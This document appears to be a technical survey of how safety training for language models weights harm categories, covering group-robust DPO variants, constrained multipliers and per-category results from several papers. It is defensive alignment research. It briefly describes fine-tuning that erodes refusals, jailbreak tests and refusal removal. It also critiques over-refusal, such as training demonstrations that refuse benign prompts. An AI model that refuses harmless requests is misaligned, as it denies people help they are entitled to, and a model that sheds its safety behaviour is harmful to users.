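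*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compared training on "global" harms, which are recognised across cultures, with training on "local" harms, which are specific to a place or culture. One model, trained with DPO, produced harmful output least often overall when all its safety examples were local, a relative reduction of 71.1%. This suggests that training on local harms also reduces global ones, but both groups contain many kinds of harm.

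Classifiers give some indirect evidence. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained a model to detect unsafe prompts after removing four risk topics from its training data. On three of those topics, the model did about as well as a version trained on every topic, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. Refusals may transfer less well than detection, because a chatbot can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it.

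Other experiments looked for shared mechanisms inside models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned parameters using prompts about one kind of harm and tested the model on another, after excluding prompts that belonged to both. It concludes that different harms share a mechanism for producing harmful responses. If so, safety training on one category could change behaviour on many.

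Training on one group can affect a second group more than training on the second affects the first. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) removed a model's refusals for one concept at a time. Removing them for cybersecurity mainly affected a broader concept labelled "safety", while removing them for safety affected nearly every other concept. The pattern matched the overlap between the concepts in the model's internal representations. The effects of training a model to refuse more may spread differently.

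Giving harmful text no weight in pretraining may also leave a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), after further training on harmless mathematics problems, a model pretrained only on the safest text was easier to attack than one pretrained on the whole dataset. Adding refusals written in response to very unsafe text made the model safer. The paper's likely explanation is that a model needs some exposure to unsafe patterns.

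None of these experiments trains the same model separately on each harm category and measures the effect on all the others. With twelve categories, Skill-It's approach would need twelve training runs to measure each category's effect on itself and the others, or 144 effects in total. If each category had 100 test prompts and an unsafe-response rate of about 10%, the standard error of a difference between two models would be about 4 percentage points, so only large effects would be detectable.

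The linear formula behind the matrix may also fit safety training poorly. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on nine instruction-following tasks for their Aioli paper, the formula explained only 42% of the variation in loss on average, compared with 95% in their pretraining experiments. It fit tasks with open-ended answers better (73%) than yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks (17%), where the loss often stopped improving early. Short, standard refusals might behave more like the multiple-choice tasks.

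## Group-robust methods applied to safety training

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to preference training, grouping people who prefer different answers. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using each country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the dispreferred one. The prompt includes the group, so the model can learn a different answer for each country, and training adjusts each group's weight according to its accumulated preference loss. Averaged over five runs, the worst group had a lower loss than under ordinary preference training, and the model ranked that group's answers more accurately. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty. They suggest that groups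 could also be topics, such as helpful and harmful examples, but their experiments cover only countries and synthetic groups, so the results measure how evenly a model fits people's opinions rather than how safely it behaves.

### Harmlessness as a single group

AutoMixAlign applies the worst-group objective to a mixture of tasks, one of which is harmlessness. Corrado and colleagues first train a specialist model on each task with DPO and record its loss on every training pair. They then train the main model to solve

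$$\min_\theta\max_i\ \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\{\ell_\theta(z)-\ell_i(z),\,0\},$$

where $D_i$ is the set of $n_i$ preference pairs for task $i$, and $\ell_\theta(z)$ and $\ell_i(z)$ are the preference losses of the main model and the specialist on pair $z$. The weights move towards the task with the largest average clipped excess loss.

DoReMi's reference model affects only the weights, but AutoMixAlign's specialists also determine which pairs train the model, because a pair has no gradient once the model's loss on it falls below the specialist's. Suppose the specialist's loss is 0.10 on each of two pairs, and the model's losses are 0.40 and 0.05. The first pair contributes its full gradient, while the second contributes nothing unless the model's loss on it rises above 0.10. This keeps the model from training further on pairs where it already matches the specialist. However, each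 specialist trains for three passes on the same pairs later used to compute the excess loss, so memorisation could lower the specialist's losses and bring the excess loss close to the raw preference loss.

AutoMixAlign has two versions. The reweighting version draws the same number of pairs from every task and multiplies each task's loss by its weight. The resampling version draws tasks in proportion to their weights, with a uniform floor, and counts every pair equally. Its weight update is

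$$q_i\leftarrow\frac{q_i\exp\!\big(\eta\,\bar E_i/q_i\big)}{\sum_k q_k\exp\!\big(\eta\,\bar E_k/q_k\big)},$$

where $\bar E_i$ is the average clipped excess loss on task $i$ in the current batch, or zero if the batch has no pairs from that task. The division by $q_i$ comes from EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options when only the chosen option's result is visible. If a step draws a single task, a task with a 10% chance of selection and an excess loss of 0.3 contributes 3 when drawn, which averages 0.3 per step.

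But AutoMixAlign draws a whole batch at each step, and with two or three tasks most batches contain all of them, so a task with a low weight gets the enlarged signal at almost every step. If the excess losses stay constant and the steps are small, the weights settle in proportion to the excess losses, as they do in CTC-DRO with the strongest smoothing. This fits Corrado and colleagues' run on helpfulness and coding, where the task with a slightly larger excess loss ended with a slightly larger weight. The resampling version therefore probably favors the worst task less strongly in practice than its worst-group objective suggests.

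### Better average scores with more toxic outputs

The main three-task experiment trained Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on conversations from Chatbot Arena for helpfulness, CodeUltraFeedback for coding and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. Two tests measured helpfulness and two measured coding. The only safety test was ToxiGen, a hate speech test that measures the share of outputs that are not toxic.

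| Training | IFEval / AlpacaEval (helpfulness) | MBPP / HumanEval (coding) | ToxiGen | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.30 / 8.64 | 49.90 / 50.46 | 51.60 | 39.18 |
| Standard, all data pooled | 38.63 / 11.32 | 50.00 / 54.88 | 99.91 | 50.95 |
| Uniform mixture of tasks | 47.50 / 11.78 | 27.70 / 37.80 | 99.99 | 44.96 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 48.43 / 17.77 | 54.32 / 55.49 | 95.91 | 54.38 |
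| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 43.62 / 13.04 | 55.76 / 53.66 | 99.80 | 53.18 |

The reweighting version had the best average, 3.4 points above standard training. Corrado and colleagues report a larger gain of 9.42 in their introduction, which compares it with the uniform mixture, a baseline that did badly on coding. But the reweighting version also had the lowest ToxiGen score of the trained models in the table, with 4.09% of its outputs toxic, compared with 0.09% under standard training. This difference lowers the average by only 0.8 points because ToxiGen counts for one fifth of it.

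A group-robust method can trade some safety for gains on other tasks even when it works as intended. Once the model is close to the harmlessness specialist, the excess loss on that task is small, so the method shifts weight to tasks with more room to improve. But a small gap in preference loss can still correspond to a large relative change in toxic outputs. The resampling version had a slightly lower average but kept ToxiGen at 99.80, so a developer who cared most about safety would probably prefer it.

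Equal weights can also provide much of the benefit. In a two-task experiment with UltraFeedback (another helpfulness dataset) and PKU-SafeRLHF, the average score was 49.37 with pooled data, 53.21 with a uniform mixture, 53.50 with adaptive reweighting and 53.81 with adaptive resampling. The adaptive methods added at most 0.6 points to the score of the uniform mixture, which had done poorly in the three-task experiment. A developer can't know in advance whether equal weights will work well.

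Neither experiment measured worst-category safety. All the harms in PKU-SafeRLHF share one weight, so the adversary can raise the weight of harmlessness as a whole but not the weight of self-harm or fraud alone. A model could match the harmlessness specialist on average but do much worse on a rare harm, and a hate-speech test would not reveal this.

### When resampling beats reweighting

Corrado and colleagues also built an eleven-task test to show a weakness of the reweighting version. One task had 10,000 harmlessness pairs, and the other ten each had the same 250 coding pairs. They trained for one epoch, or 12,500 pairs. Because the reweighting version draws equally from every task, it trained on only about 1,136 harmlessness pairs, and its share of non-toxic outputs reached at most 90%. The resampling version could draw harmlessness pairs more often and quickly reached almost 100%.

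The ten identical tasks make this an artificial test, but a safety dataset with many harm categories would create a similar situation. Under uniform sampling from eleven categories, the worst category supplies one eleventh of the examples, whatever its weight. To give it half the weight, the reweighting version must multiply its losses by 5.5, which makes the gradient noisier and limits the number of different examples the model sees.

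Resampling helped here because the harmlessness task had 10,000 pairs to draw from. The test therefore supports resampling a neglected category that has plenty of data, but not a very small one, where resampling would mostly repeat the same examples.

### Groups formed by what a model forgets

Safety training can wear off when someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose. This can happen even if the new data are harmless, and a few harmful examples make it worse. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, found that some safety examples were consistently easier to forget than others, and used this to form groups:

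1. Take a safety-trained model and fine-tune it on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples.
2. During this run, test the model repeatedly on the prompts from its safety training.
3. Put a prompt in the vulnerable group if it ever draws a harmful response after drawing a safe one at the start. Put all other prompts in the invulnerable group.
4. Train the model that will face the real fine-tuning with group DRO over these two groups.

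The signal that moves the weights includes how easily a small change to the model's parameters would undo the training. For group $i$ with loss $\ell_i$, it is

$$f_i(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_i(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\rVert}.$$

The perturbation $\varepsilon_i$ moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest. For a small $\rho$, this adds about $\rho\lVert\nabla\ell_i\rVert$ to the loss. The share $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe responses and then learns to keep them when its parameters shift.

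This signal can remain useful after the model has memorised its training data. Suppose both groups' losses are close to zero, but near the minimum one grows like $\tfrac12 x^2$ and the other like $2x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum. With $\rho=0.5$, the perturbed losses are about 0.125 and 0.5, so the adversary can still give more weight to the more fragile group, which it couldn't do from the original losses.

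An adversarial sampler chooses one group at each step, with probabilities set by the EXP3 rule. The model then takes a gradient step on $f_i$ using examples from the chosen group. Because each step measures only one group's loss, dividing that loss by the group's probability correctly adjusts for the sampling. The same division would not be correct for AutoMixAlign's mixed batches.

### How well the safety training survived

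Chen and colleagues trained Llama 7B on 2,000 safe responses, then fine-tuned it on four other tasks with 10% harmful examples mixed in. They measured the share of harmful outputs on unseen malicious instructions. The table compares ordinary safety training, the new method and Vaccine, an earlier defence that perturbs the model's internal representations during training.

| Later fine-tuning task | Ordinary (%) | Vaccine (%) | Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (%) |
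|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 32.87 | 27.69 | 20.00 |
| News topics (AG News) | 33.07 | 30.28 | 21.12 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 41.63 | 34.66 | 31.08 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 30.48 | 32.47 | 27.09 |
| Average | 34.51 | 31.28 | 24.82 |

Average performance on the new tasks hardly changed, at 56.77% with the method and 56.23% with ordinary training. The method also lowered harmful outputs from 23.11% to 12.35% when the later data for SST-2 contained no harmful examples. It needed about 1.5 times as many gradient computations as ordinary training, not counting the simulated fine-tuning run that forms the groups.

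The groups account for only part of the improvement. On SST-2, a version without groups had a harmful-output rate of 26.42%, about halfway between ordinary training and the full method. The rest of the improvement required both the groups and the adaptive sampler. Sampling the groups in inverse proportion to their frequency gave a rate of 28.64%, and training only on the vulnerable group gave 29.26%. Training only on the invulnerable group gave 33.98%, about the same as ordinary training.

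Randomly swapping 10% of the examples between the groups raised the rate by only 1.1 points, which is within the test's sampling error, so the method seems to tolerate some grouping mistakes. Chen and colleagues also used the same groups, which they had identified with a Llama model, to train Qwen2.5 7B. Its harmful outputs after five epochs of later fine-tuning fell from 33.07% to 22.11%, which suggests that an example's vulnerability depends partly on the example itself.

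Yet grouping by forgetting misses harms that the model never learned to handle. If a prompt already gets a harmful response before the simulated fine-tuning, its status can't get worse, so the rule puts it in the invulnerable group. Suppose the model refuses 95% of fraud requests at first and then forgets half of those refusals, but never refuses self-harm requests. Nearly half of the fraud prompts would enter the vulnerable group, while all the self-harm prompts would enter the invulnerable group. The adversary would raise the weight of the self-harm prompts only if the invulnerable group as a whole had the higher loss.

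Chen and colleagues report that vulnerable examples are often underrepresented in the safety data, so the vulnerable group may contain many examples from rare harm categories. However, they measured only overall harmful outputs. These could fall because the model better retained safe behavior on common harms, even if safe behavior on a rare harm remained just as easy to forget.

### A reward model for each harm category

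*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents DR-IRL, a method that starts from seven harm categories: insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, threats to privacy or property, and unethical behaviour. Each category has 1,000 prompts, so the safety data form a uniform mixture.

For every category, they train a separate reward model, which scores responses. A language model writes an example refusal for each prompt, preceded by a few short reasoning steps. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds rewards that rate these examples above the model's own responses. In the final stage, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and the category's reward model scores them. The training signal for response $i$ is

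$$A_i=\alpha\,\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\alpha$ is a multiplier for the difficulty of the prompt. The mean and standard deviation cover the responses to that one prompt. This comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, which shares the abbreviation GRPO with the method of Ramesh and colleagues, although its "groups" are sets of responses to the same prompt.

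The multiplier has two parts, neither of which compares one category with another. The first is $\sigma(\delta)/\sigma(\bar\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the difference in meaning between the model's response and the example refusal, and $\bar\delta$ is the average difference in the category. The second compares the category's average reward gap before and after removing outliers.

DR-IRL changes the emphasis on individual prompts within a category but doesn't move weight to the worst category. Suppose the model's responses differ from the examples by 0.1 on every privacy prompt and by 0.9 on every mental-health prompt. The first part of the multiplier is still 1 for every prompt in both categories. Within a category where differences range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, this part ranges only from about 0.80 to 1.17. Standardising the rewards also removes differences in scale between the seven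 reward models, so a category doesn't get more training because its rewards are larger.

Cheng and colleagues describe the multiplier inconsistently. They associate high values with easy examples in one passage, but say elsewhere that the method concentrates on the most challenging ones. In their formula, the first part of the multiplier is higher when the model's response is further from the example refusal than is usual for its category.

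Llama 3.1 8B trained with standard GRPO scored 0.811 on StrongReject, a jailbreak test on which 1 is the safest score. It scored 0.892 with the category-specific reward models and 0.936 when Cheng and colleagues added the difficulty multiplier. The multiplier helped Qwen2 7B much more, raising its score from 0.596 to 0.880. Switching from standard GRPO to category-specific rewards also changed the training data, so that comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having seven reward models.

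A more direct comparison on Llama found a score of 0.918 with one reward model and 0.936 with seven. The seven models took about 120 GPU-hours to train, 20 more than the single one. The gain is small, so much of the method's safety improvement probably comes from something other than the additional reward models. Some attacks also remained effective. The refusal rate against AutoDAN, which searches for natural-looking jailbreak prompts, was 59.00%, compared with 55.75% for the original model.

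Cheng and colleagues measured refusals separately in all seven categories and report that DR-IRL had the highest rate in every category on both models. This is better evidence about category-level safety than an overall score, but it doesn't show how much the uniform data contributed. Refusal is also a poor target for some of the prompts. One prompt remarks that men, too, often face unfair treatment and asks for no dangerous help, but the demonstration refuses to discuss it. Another demonstration responds to a stereotype about rural children by claiming a language barrier. A high refusal rate on such prompts may mean that the model has learned to avoid the subject.

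### Protecting users or limiting severe responses

Cat-DPO adapts DPO to harm categories, while other recent work applies robust training to other kinds of groups. *TPO* (2026) presents a hierarchy of robust objectives for preference training to make models reliable across user populations and deployment environments. Its focus on underrepresented populations is closer to that of Ramesh and colleagues than to protecting a neglected harm category.

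*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead controls the distribution of harm across responses. It gives each response a harm score and requires the trained model to be no more likely than a baseline model to produce a response above any given score. This is stricter than limiting the average score, which could stay the same if many mildly harmful responses improved and a few became much worse.

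A model can satisfy a constraint on the overall distribution of severe responses while getting worse in one category. Suppose half the prompts are about fraud and half about weapons, and the baseline gives a severely harmful response to 5% of each. A trained model that gives none on fraud and 10% on weapons has the same overall distribution. Detecting the change would require applying the constraint to each category separately.

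### Rare categories can improve without category weights

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, made models safer on rare harms without giving any category its own weight. Their method, Staged-Competence, orders preference pairs from easy to hard:

1. Generate a response from the model before safety training.
2. Use text embeddings to compare it with the safe and unsafe responses in the pair. The closer it is to the safe one, relative to the unsafe one, the easier the pair.
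3. Sort the pairs by difficulty and divide them into three equal buckets.
4. Train with DPO on one bucket at a time, gradually admitting the harder pairs in each. Half of a bucket is available after about a quarter of its training steps.
5. After each bucket, use the newly trained model as the starting policy for the next.

The last step changes the loss as well as the order of the data, because a new starting policy resets the DPO loss to log 2 on every pair, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly can still produce a strong gradient. If a developer combined this method with category weights based on preference loss, all categories would have the same loss at the start of each stage.

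Kumar and colleagues first cleaned the data. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, because the labels mark only which of two responses is safer, and the safer one may still be harmful. After removing such pairs, and pairs with similar problems in a second dataset, they kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. AutoMixAlign also took its harmlessness group from PKU-SafeRLHF. Giving that group more weight teaches the model to prefer the less harmful response, but many of the pairs don't teach it to respond safely.

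They tested the method on versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other developers had removed the original safety behaviour. The harmful-response rate fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9% with the method, averaged over three training runs per model and three sets of harmful prompts. The table shows some of the harm categories in the test prompts.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts (%) | Harmful responses, standard DPO (%) | Harmful responses, Staged-Competence (%) |
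|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Privacy violation | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Economic harm | 3.4 | 32.6 | 8.2 |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 36.2 | 4.5 |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| Political campaigning | 1.7 | 43.5 | 15.0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3 | 42.3 | 18.7 |
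| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, but their harmful-response rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. The highest rate in any named category fell from 43.5% (political campaigning) to 18.7% (professional advice). Rates were higher in a leftover category of prompts that were not clearly harmful, falling from 51.8% to 32.1%. Better training on the same mixture can therefore also lower the highest category rate, so group-robust methods need to beat stronger baselines than standard DPO.

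Kumar and colleagues point out that the gain was larger for rare categories. Across categories with less than 5% of the training prompts each, the rate fell by 22.2 points, compared with 12.1 points for the others. But the rare categories started with a higher rate, and the relative reductions were almost the same, at 75% and 73%. The method seems to have made the model safer in general rather than specifically compensating for a lack of data.

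Categories with less training data also didn't always have higher failure rates. Child sexual abuse was the rarest category in training and had no recorded harmful responses under either method, while illegal activity was one of the most common and had a harmful response rate of 21.6% under standard DPO. Giving more weight to categories only because they had less data would not have accounted for this difference.

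Each model refused at most 1.1% of the safe prompts in XSTest on average, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. Scores on MMLU fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Kumar and colleagues also compared the judge's labels with people's on 200 responses. The labels matched on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge passed a response that people considered unsafe. The rates in the table may therefore be somewhat too low, and the check is too small to show whether this error differs between categories.

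### A fixed safety share in a production model

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the safety training of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that Reflection released with open weights in 2026. Reflection trained two intermediate models, one mainly for capabilities and one for alignment and safety, then used both as teachers for the final model. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the safety teacher's data during fine-tuning. Only in the reinforcement-learning stage that followed did safety receive a fixed 5% of the mixture.

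Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both covered every harm category in Reflection's policy. To build the fine-tuning data, developers repeatedly trained a model, looked for prompts that made it behave harmfully or refuse unnecessarily, and added those prompts to the next round's data. The reinforcement-learning tasks included single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tool use, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. A judge rewarded the model for answering harmless requests and for refusing harmful ones or redirecting them to safer help.

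The recipe also adapts to the model's failures. Before reinforcement learning, the developers removed tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably. Suppose they began with 1,000 fraud tasks and 1,000 biological weapons tasks, and the model reliably handled 90% of the fraud tasks but only 60% of the weapons tasks. Filtering would leave 100 fraud tasks and 400 weapons tasks, so the weapons category would have 80% of the remaining tasks without an exponentiated gradient update. The filter relies directly on the model's behaviour rather than on a training loss, but the developers applied it only once, and the total safety share stayed at 5%.

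Reinforcement learning raised the safety teacher's rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by a relative 8.3%, but lowered its rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. Combining the two teachers then partly reversed both changes, lowering the first rate by a relative 4.4% and raising the second by 9.9%. Later training may therefore weaken the effect of a weight that protects a harm category in one stage.

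Reflection did measure safety by category, using a test with 15 harm categories and 100 human-written conversations in each. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests on average, ranging from 83.3% for biological weapons to 96.0% for adult sexual content. It answered 81.5% of the harmless requests.

| Model | Lowest category rate (%) | Highest category rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 83.3, biological weapons | 96.0, adult sexual content |
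| GPT-OSS 120B | 72.3, suicide and self-harm | 95.0, hate and harassment |
| Muse Glimmer | 71.4, adult sexual content | 91.5, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.4, biological weapons | 61.7, privacy violations |

Beam's lowest rate was higher than that of any of the other twelve models compared. This shows that a model can do fairly well in every tested category when safety has a fixed total share, but not that the fixed share caused the result, because the models differ in much more than their safety mixtures. Reflection also designed both the test and the training reward, which score responses similarly.

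Beam's ranking of categories is also uncertain. Each category contains roughly 70 to 150 harmful requests, counting those within longer conversations. If all 15 categories had the same true rate of 89% and the requests were independent, sampling noise alone would produce an expected gap of about 9 to 13 points between the highest and lowest. Beam's observed gap is 12.7 points, so a developer who used these results to choose a category for extra training could easily be responding to sampling noise.

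## Whether the worst category should get the most weight

A developer who knew every category's true unsafe-response rate would still have to decide whether the worst category deserves the most training. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. The losses are comparable, so the category with the highest loss is the one where the model does worst.
2. Failures matter equally in every category.
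3. More weight on a category reduces its failures.

Token and preference losses often violate the first premise, but unsafe-response rates come closer to meeting it. The second premise is a judgement about harm, so better measurement can't settle it. The third premise fails when a category has bad labels or very few examples, or when data from another category would help it more.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs a further assumption. If failures matter equally, the obvious aim is to minimize their number. Cutting the unsafe-response rate from 20% to 15% in a category with 100 requests a month prevents five failures a month, while cutting it from 3% to 2% in a category with 10,000 monthly requests prevents 100. A developer who prefers the first reduction must care about the highest rate for its own sake or be unsure which requests users will send. Uncertainty about future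 requests is the usual justification for group DRO, because a low worst-group loss guarantees a low average loss on any mixture of the groups.

Attackers can look for the category where the model is weakest, which is another reason to give that category the most weight if they want any harmful output, for example to embarrass the developer. The reason doesn't apply to attackers with a specific goal, such as building a weapon, who gain nothing from a model that is weak on insults.

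### A frequent minor harm and a rare grave one

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 20% of requests for personal insults and to 2% of requests for help with biological weapons. Ten exponentiated gradient updates on these rates, starting from equal weights with a step size of 1, put 86% of the weight on insults. The MLCommons rates on plain prompts would similarly put more weight on sexual content than on weapons.

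If users send 100,000 requests for insults a month and 100 about weapons, the model fails 20,000 times on insults and twice on weapons. The weapons failures do more total harm if each is more than 10,000 times as bad as an insult failure. Many people would accept that ratio for a response that could help start a pandemic. The weights set by the worst-category rule do not depend on this ratio.

The failure rate within a category can also change without a matching change in severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward for a response is its helpfulness multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The safety score is 0 for a severe or clear violation and between 0 and 1 for a borderline, less serious one.

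One experiment compared two models that differed only in safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained with this reward. On openly malicious requests about illicit activity, the second model gave slightly more unsafe responses, but the extra failures were probably less severe. On a mix of innocent and malicious requests about illicit behaviour, outside reviewers rated 90% of the second model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the first, and the share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower. A method that counts only failures would miss much of that improvement.

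### The case for treating all harms alike

The best argument for the worst-category rule is that a developer can apply it without an agreed ranking of harms. People disagree, for example, about whether hate speech is worse than fraud. The rule also limits the developer's discretion. A company that chose its own severity scores could give high scores to harms that bring bad publicity and low scores to harms that mostly affect people with little influence.

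The rule also limits the rate in every category, including any whose importance the developer failed to recognise. If training lowers the worst rate to 5%, no category has a rate above 5%.

However, treating all harms alike also ranks them, because a percentage point of failure on insults then counts as much as a point on weapons. A 5% ceiling on failures may be stricter than necessary for insults and far too loose for weapons. The worst-category rule is therefore easier to defend among harms of roughly similar severity. A developer could sort categories into a few tiers of severity, decide how much training each tier gets, and apply the rule within each one. This requires agreement on the tiers, but not on how to rank the harms within them.

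### Severity factors, blends and caps

A severity factor $s_g$ states how bad a failure in category $g$ is compared with failures elsewhere. With $R_g$ as the unsafe-response rate, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\max_g\ s_g R_g(\theta).$$

If training equalizes $s_gR_g$ across all categories, each category's failure rate $R_g$ is inversely proportional to its factor $s_g$. Giving weapons a factor of 20 and insults a factor of 1 therefore means accepting a failure rate for insults 20 times as high as the rate for weapons. Developers may find it easier to judge that tradeoff than to choose the factors directly.

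Severity factors also magnify noise. With a factor of 20 and a step size of 1, one unsafe response in ten test prompts multiplies the weight on weapons by 7.4 before normalisation, compared with 1.1 without the factor. Grave harms need large factors, so they also need more test prompts or a smaller step size.

The factors don't account for how often each kind of request occurs. A developer who wants to minimise total harm can instead minimise $\sum_g n_gs_gR_g$, where $n_g$ is the expected number of requests in category $g$. This is ordinary training with fixed weights, and it requires a forecast of what users will ask.

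Blending the average and worst-group losses gives

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_g p_gL_g(\theta)+\alpha\max_gL_g(\theta),$$

where $p_g$ is the category's share of expected requests and $\alpha$ sets how much the worst group counts. The uniform floor is the special case in which all the shares are equal. A blend doesn't help with severity, though. In the example, insults are both the most common request and the worst category, so both terms favour them.

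Caps limit the adversary directly:

$$\min_\theta\max_{q}\ \sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)\quad\text{with } q\in\Delta_m \text{ and } q_g\le c_g.$$

Capping the weight on insults at 0.2 leaves at least 80% of the weight for other harms, however badly the model does on insults. The developer only has to decide the largest share of training that insults could deserve, which is easier than estimating how many insults are as bad as one weapons failure. But the cap still applies if the model gets much worse on insults and needs more training on them.

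### A tolerated failure rate for each category

Developers can also set a target for each category and stop pushing once the model meets it. *L3Ms* (2024) makes the general case for this approach, replacing a trial-and-error search for weights with a minimum requirement on each reward. For harm categories, the problem is

$$\min_\theta L_0(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_g(\theta)\le\tau_g\ \text{ for every category } g,$$

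where $L_0$ is the loss on ordinary helpful answers and $\tau_g$ is the tolerated failure rate. The usual solution gives each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_g\ge0$ and forms the Lagrangian

$$L_0(\theta)+\sum_g\lambda_g\big(R_g(\theta)-\tau_g\big).$$

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the same structure, with one multiplier for each of $m$ constraints. The model lowers the Lagrangian while the multipliers raise it:

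$$\lambda_g\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_g+\eta_g\,(R_g-\tau_g)\big\}.$$

Each category's multiplier $\lambda_g$ grows while the category's measured rate is above the tolerated rate and shrinks once it is below. In practice, the model would train on each category's loss multiplied by $\lambda_g$.

Because mixture weights sum to one, some category always has weight, even when the model is safe enough in every category. Multipliers have no fixed total, so the one for weapons can rise without lowering the one for fraud, and all of them can fall to zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines preference weights for objectives that can trade off against each other with multipliers for objectives that have a required level.

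Some competition remains, because large multipliers make helpfulness a smaller part of the total loss. In their Safe RLHF experiments, Ji and colleagues used a single multiplier and divided the combined loss by $1+\lambda$. With a multiplier of 3, harmlessness has three quarters of the weight and helpfulness one quarter.

### Three categories under two rules

The table compares severity factors and tolerated rates with the plain worst-category rule on three invented categories. It shows the weights and multipliers after ten updates with constant failure rates. The weights start equal and use a step size of 1. The multipliers start at zero, and each one's step size is 0.1 divided by its category's tolerated rate.

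| | Insults | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-response rate | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Weight, plain worst-category rule | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Severity factor | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Rate times severity factor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Weight, with severity factors | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Tolerated rate | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Multiplier | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Both rules move the emphasis from insults to weapons, but the multipliers depend on the step sizes. With the same step size for every category, the multiplier for fraud would grow more than three times as fast as the one for weapons, because fraud exceeds its tolerated rate by five percentage points and weapons by only 1.5. This would happen even though weapons is at four times its tolerated rate and fraud is at twice its own.

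The rules give different weights once the model improves. Suppose the rate falls to 4% on fraud and 0.4% on weapons but stays at 20% on insults. Multiplying each rate by its severity factor now gives 0.20 for insults, 0.12 for fraud and 0.08 for weapons, so insults becomes the worst category and has the largest weight after 17 more updates. With tolerated rates, all three categories meet their targets. The multipliers for fraud and weapons shrink and would reach zero after 50 and 150 updates, after which the model would train only on helpfulness. If weapons failures returned as their multiplier fell, the multiplier would rise again, ideally settling at the level that just holds the rate at 0.5%.

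### When targets are hard to meet or check

If the model cannot meet a target, the target's multiplier keeps growing and can outweigh every other term in the loss. For example, a 5% target could be out of reach in a category where the judge wrongly flags 15% of safe responses. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) lets training loosen a constraint in return for a penalty. Applied to categories, this method would replace the target $\tau_g$ with $\tau_g+u_g$ and add $\kappa u_g^2$ to the loss, where $u_g$ is the extra failure rate allowed and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. At the best choice of $u_g$, the multiplier equals $2\kappa u_g$, so it stays finite. The values of $u_g$ also show the developer which targets the model is missing and by how much.

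Strict targets are also hard to verify. A developer would need about 600 independent test prompts with no unsafe responses to be 95% confident that a category's true rate of unsafe responses is below 0.5%. Grave, rare harms need the strictest targets but often have the fewest prompts.

A category's target is still an average, so a model can meet it while failing on one kind of request in that category. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that keeping every possible response below a harm limit is hard with neural networks, so many methods limit the average instead. Hounie and colleagues tried a compromise by giving each training prompt its own constraint and multiplier.

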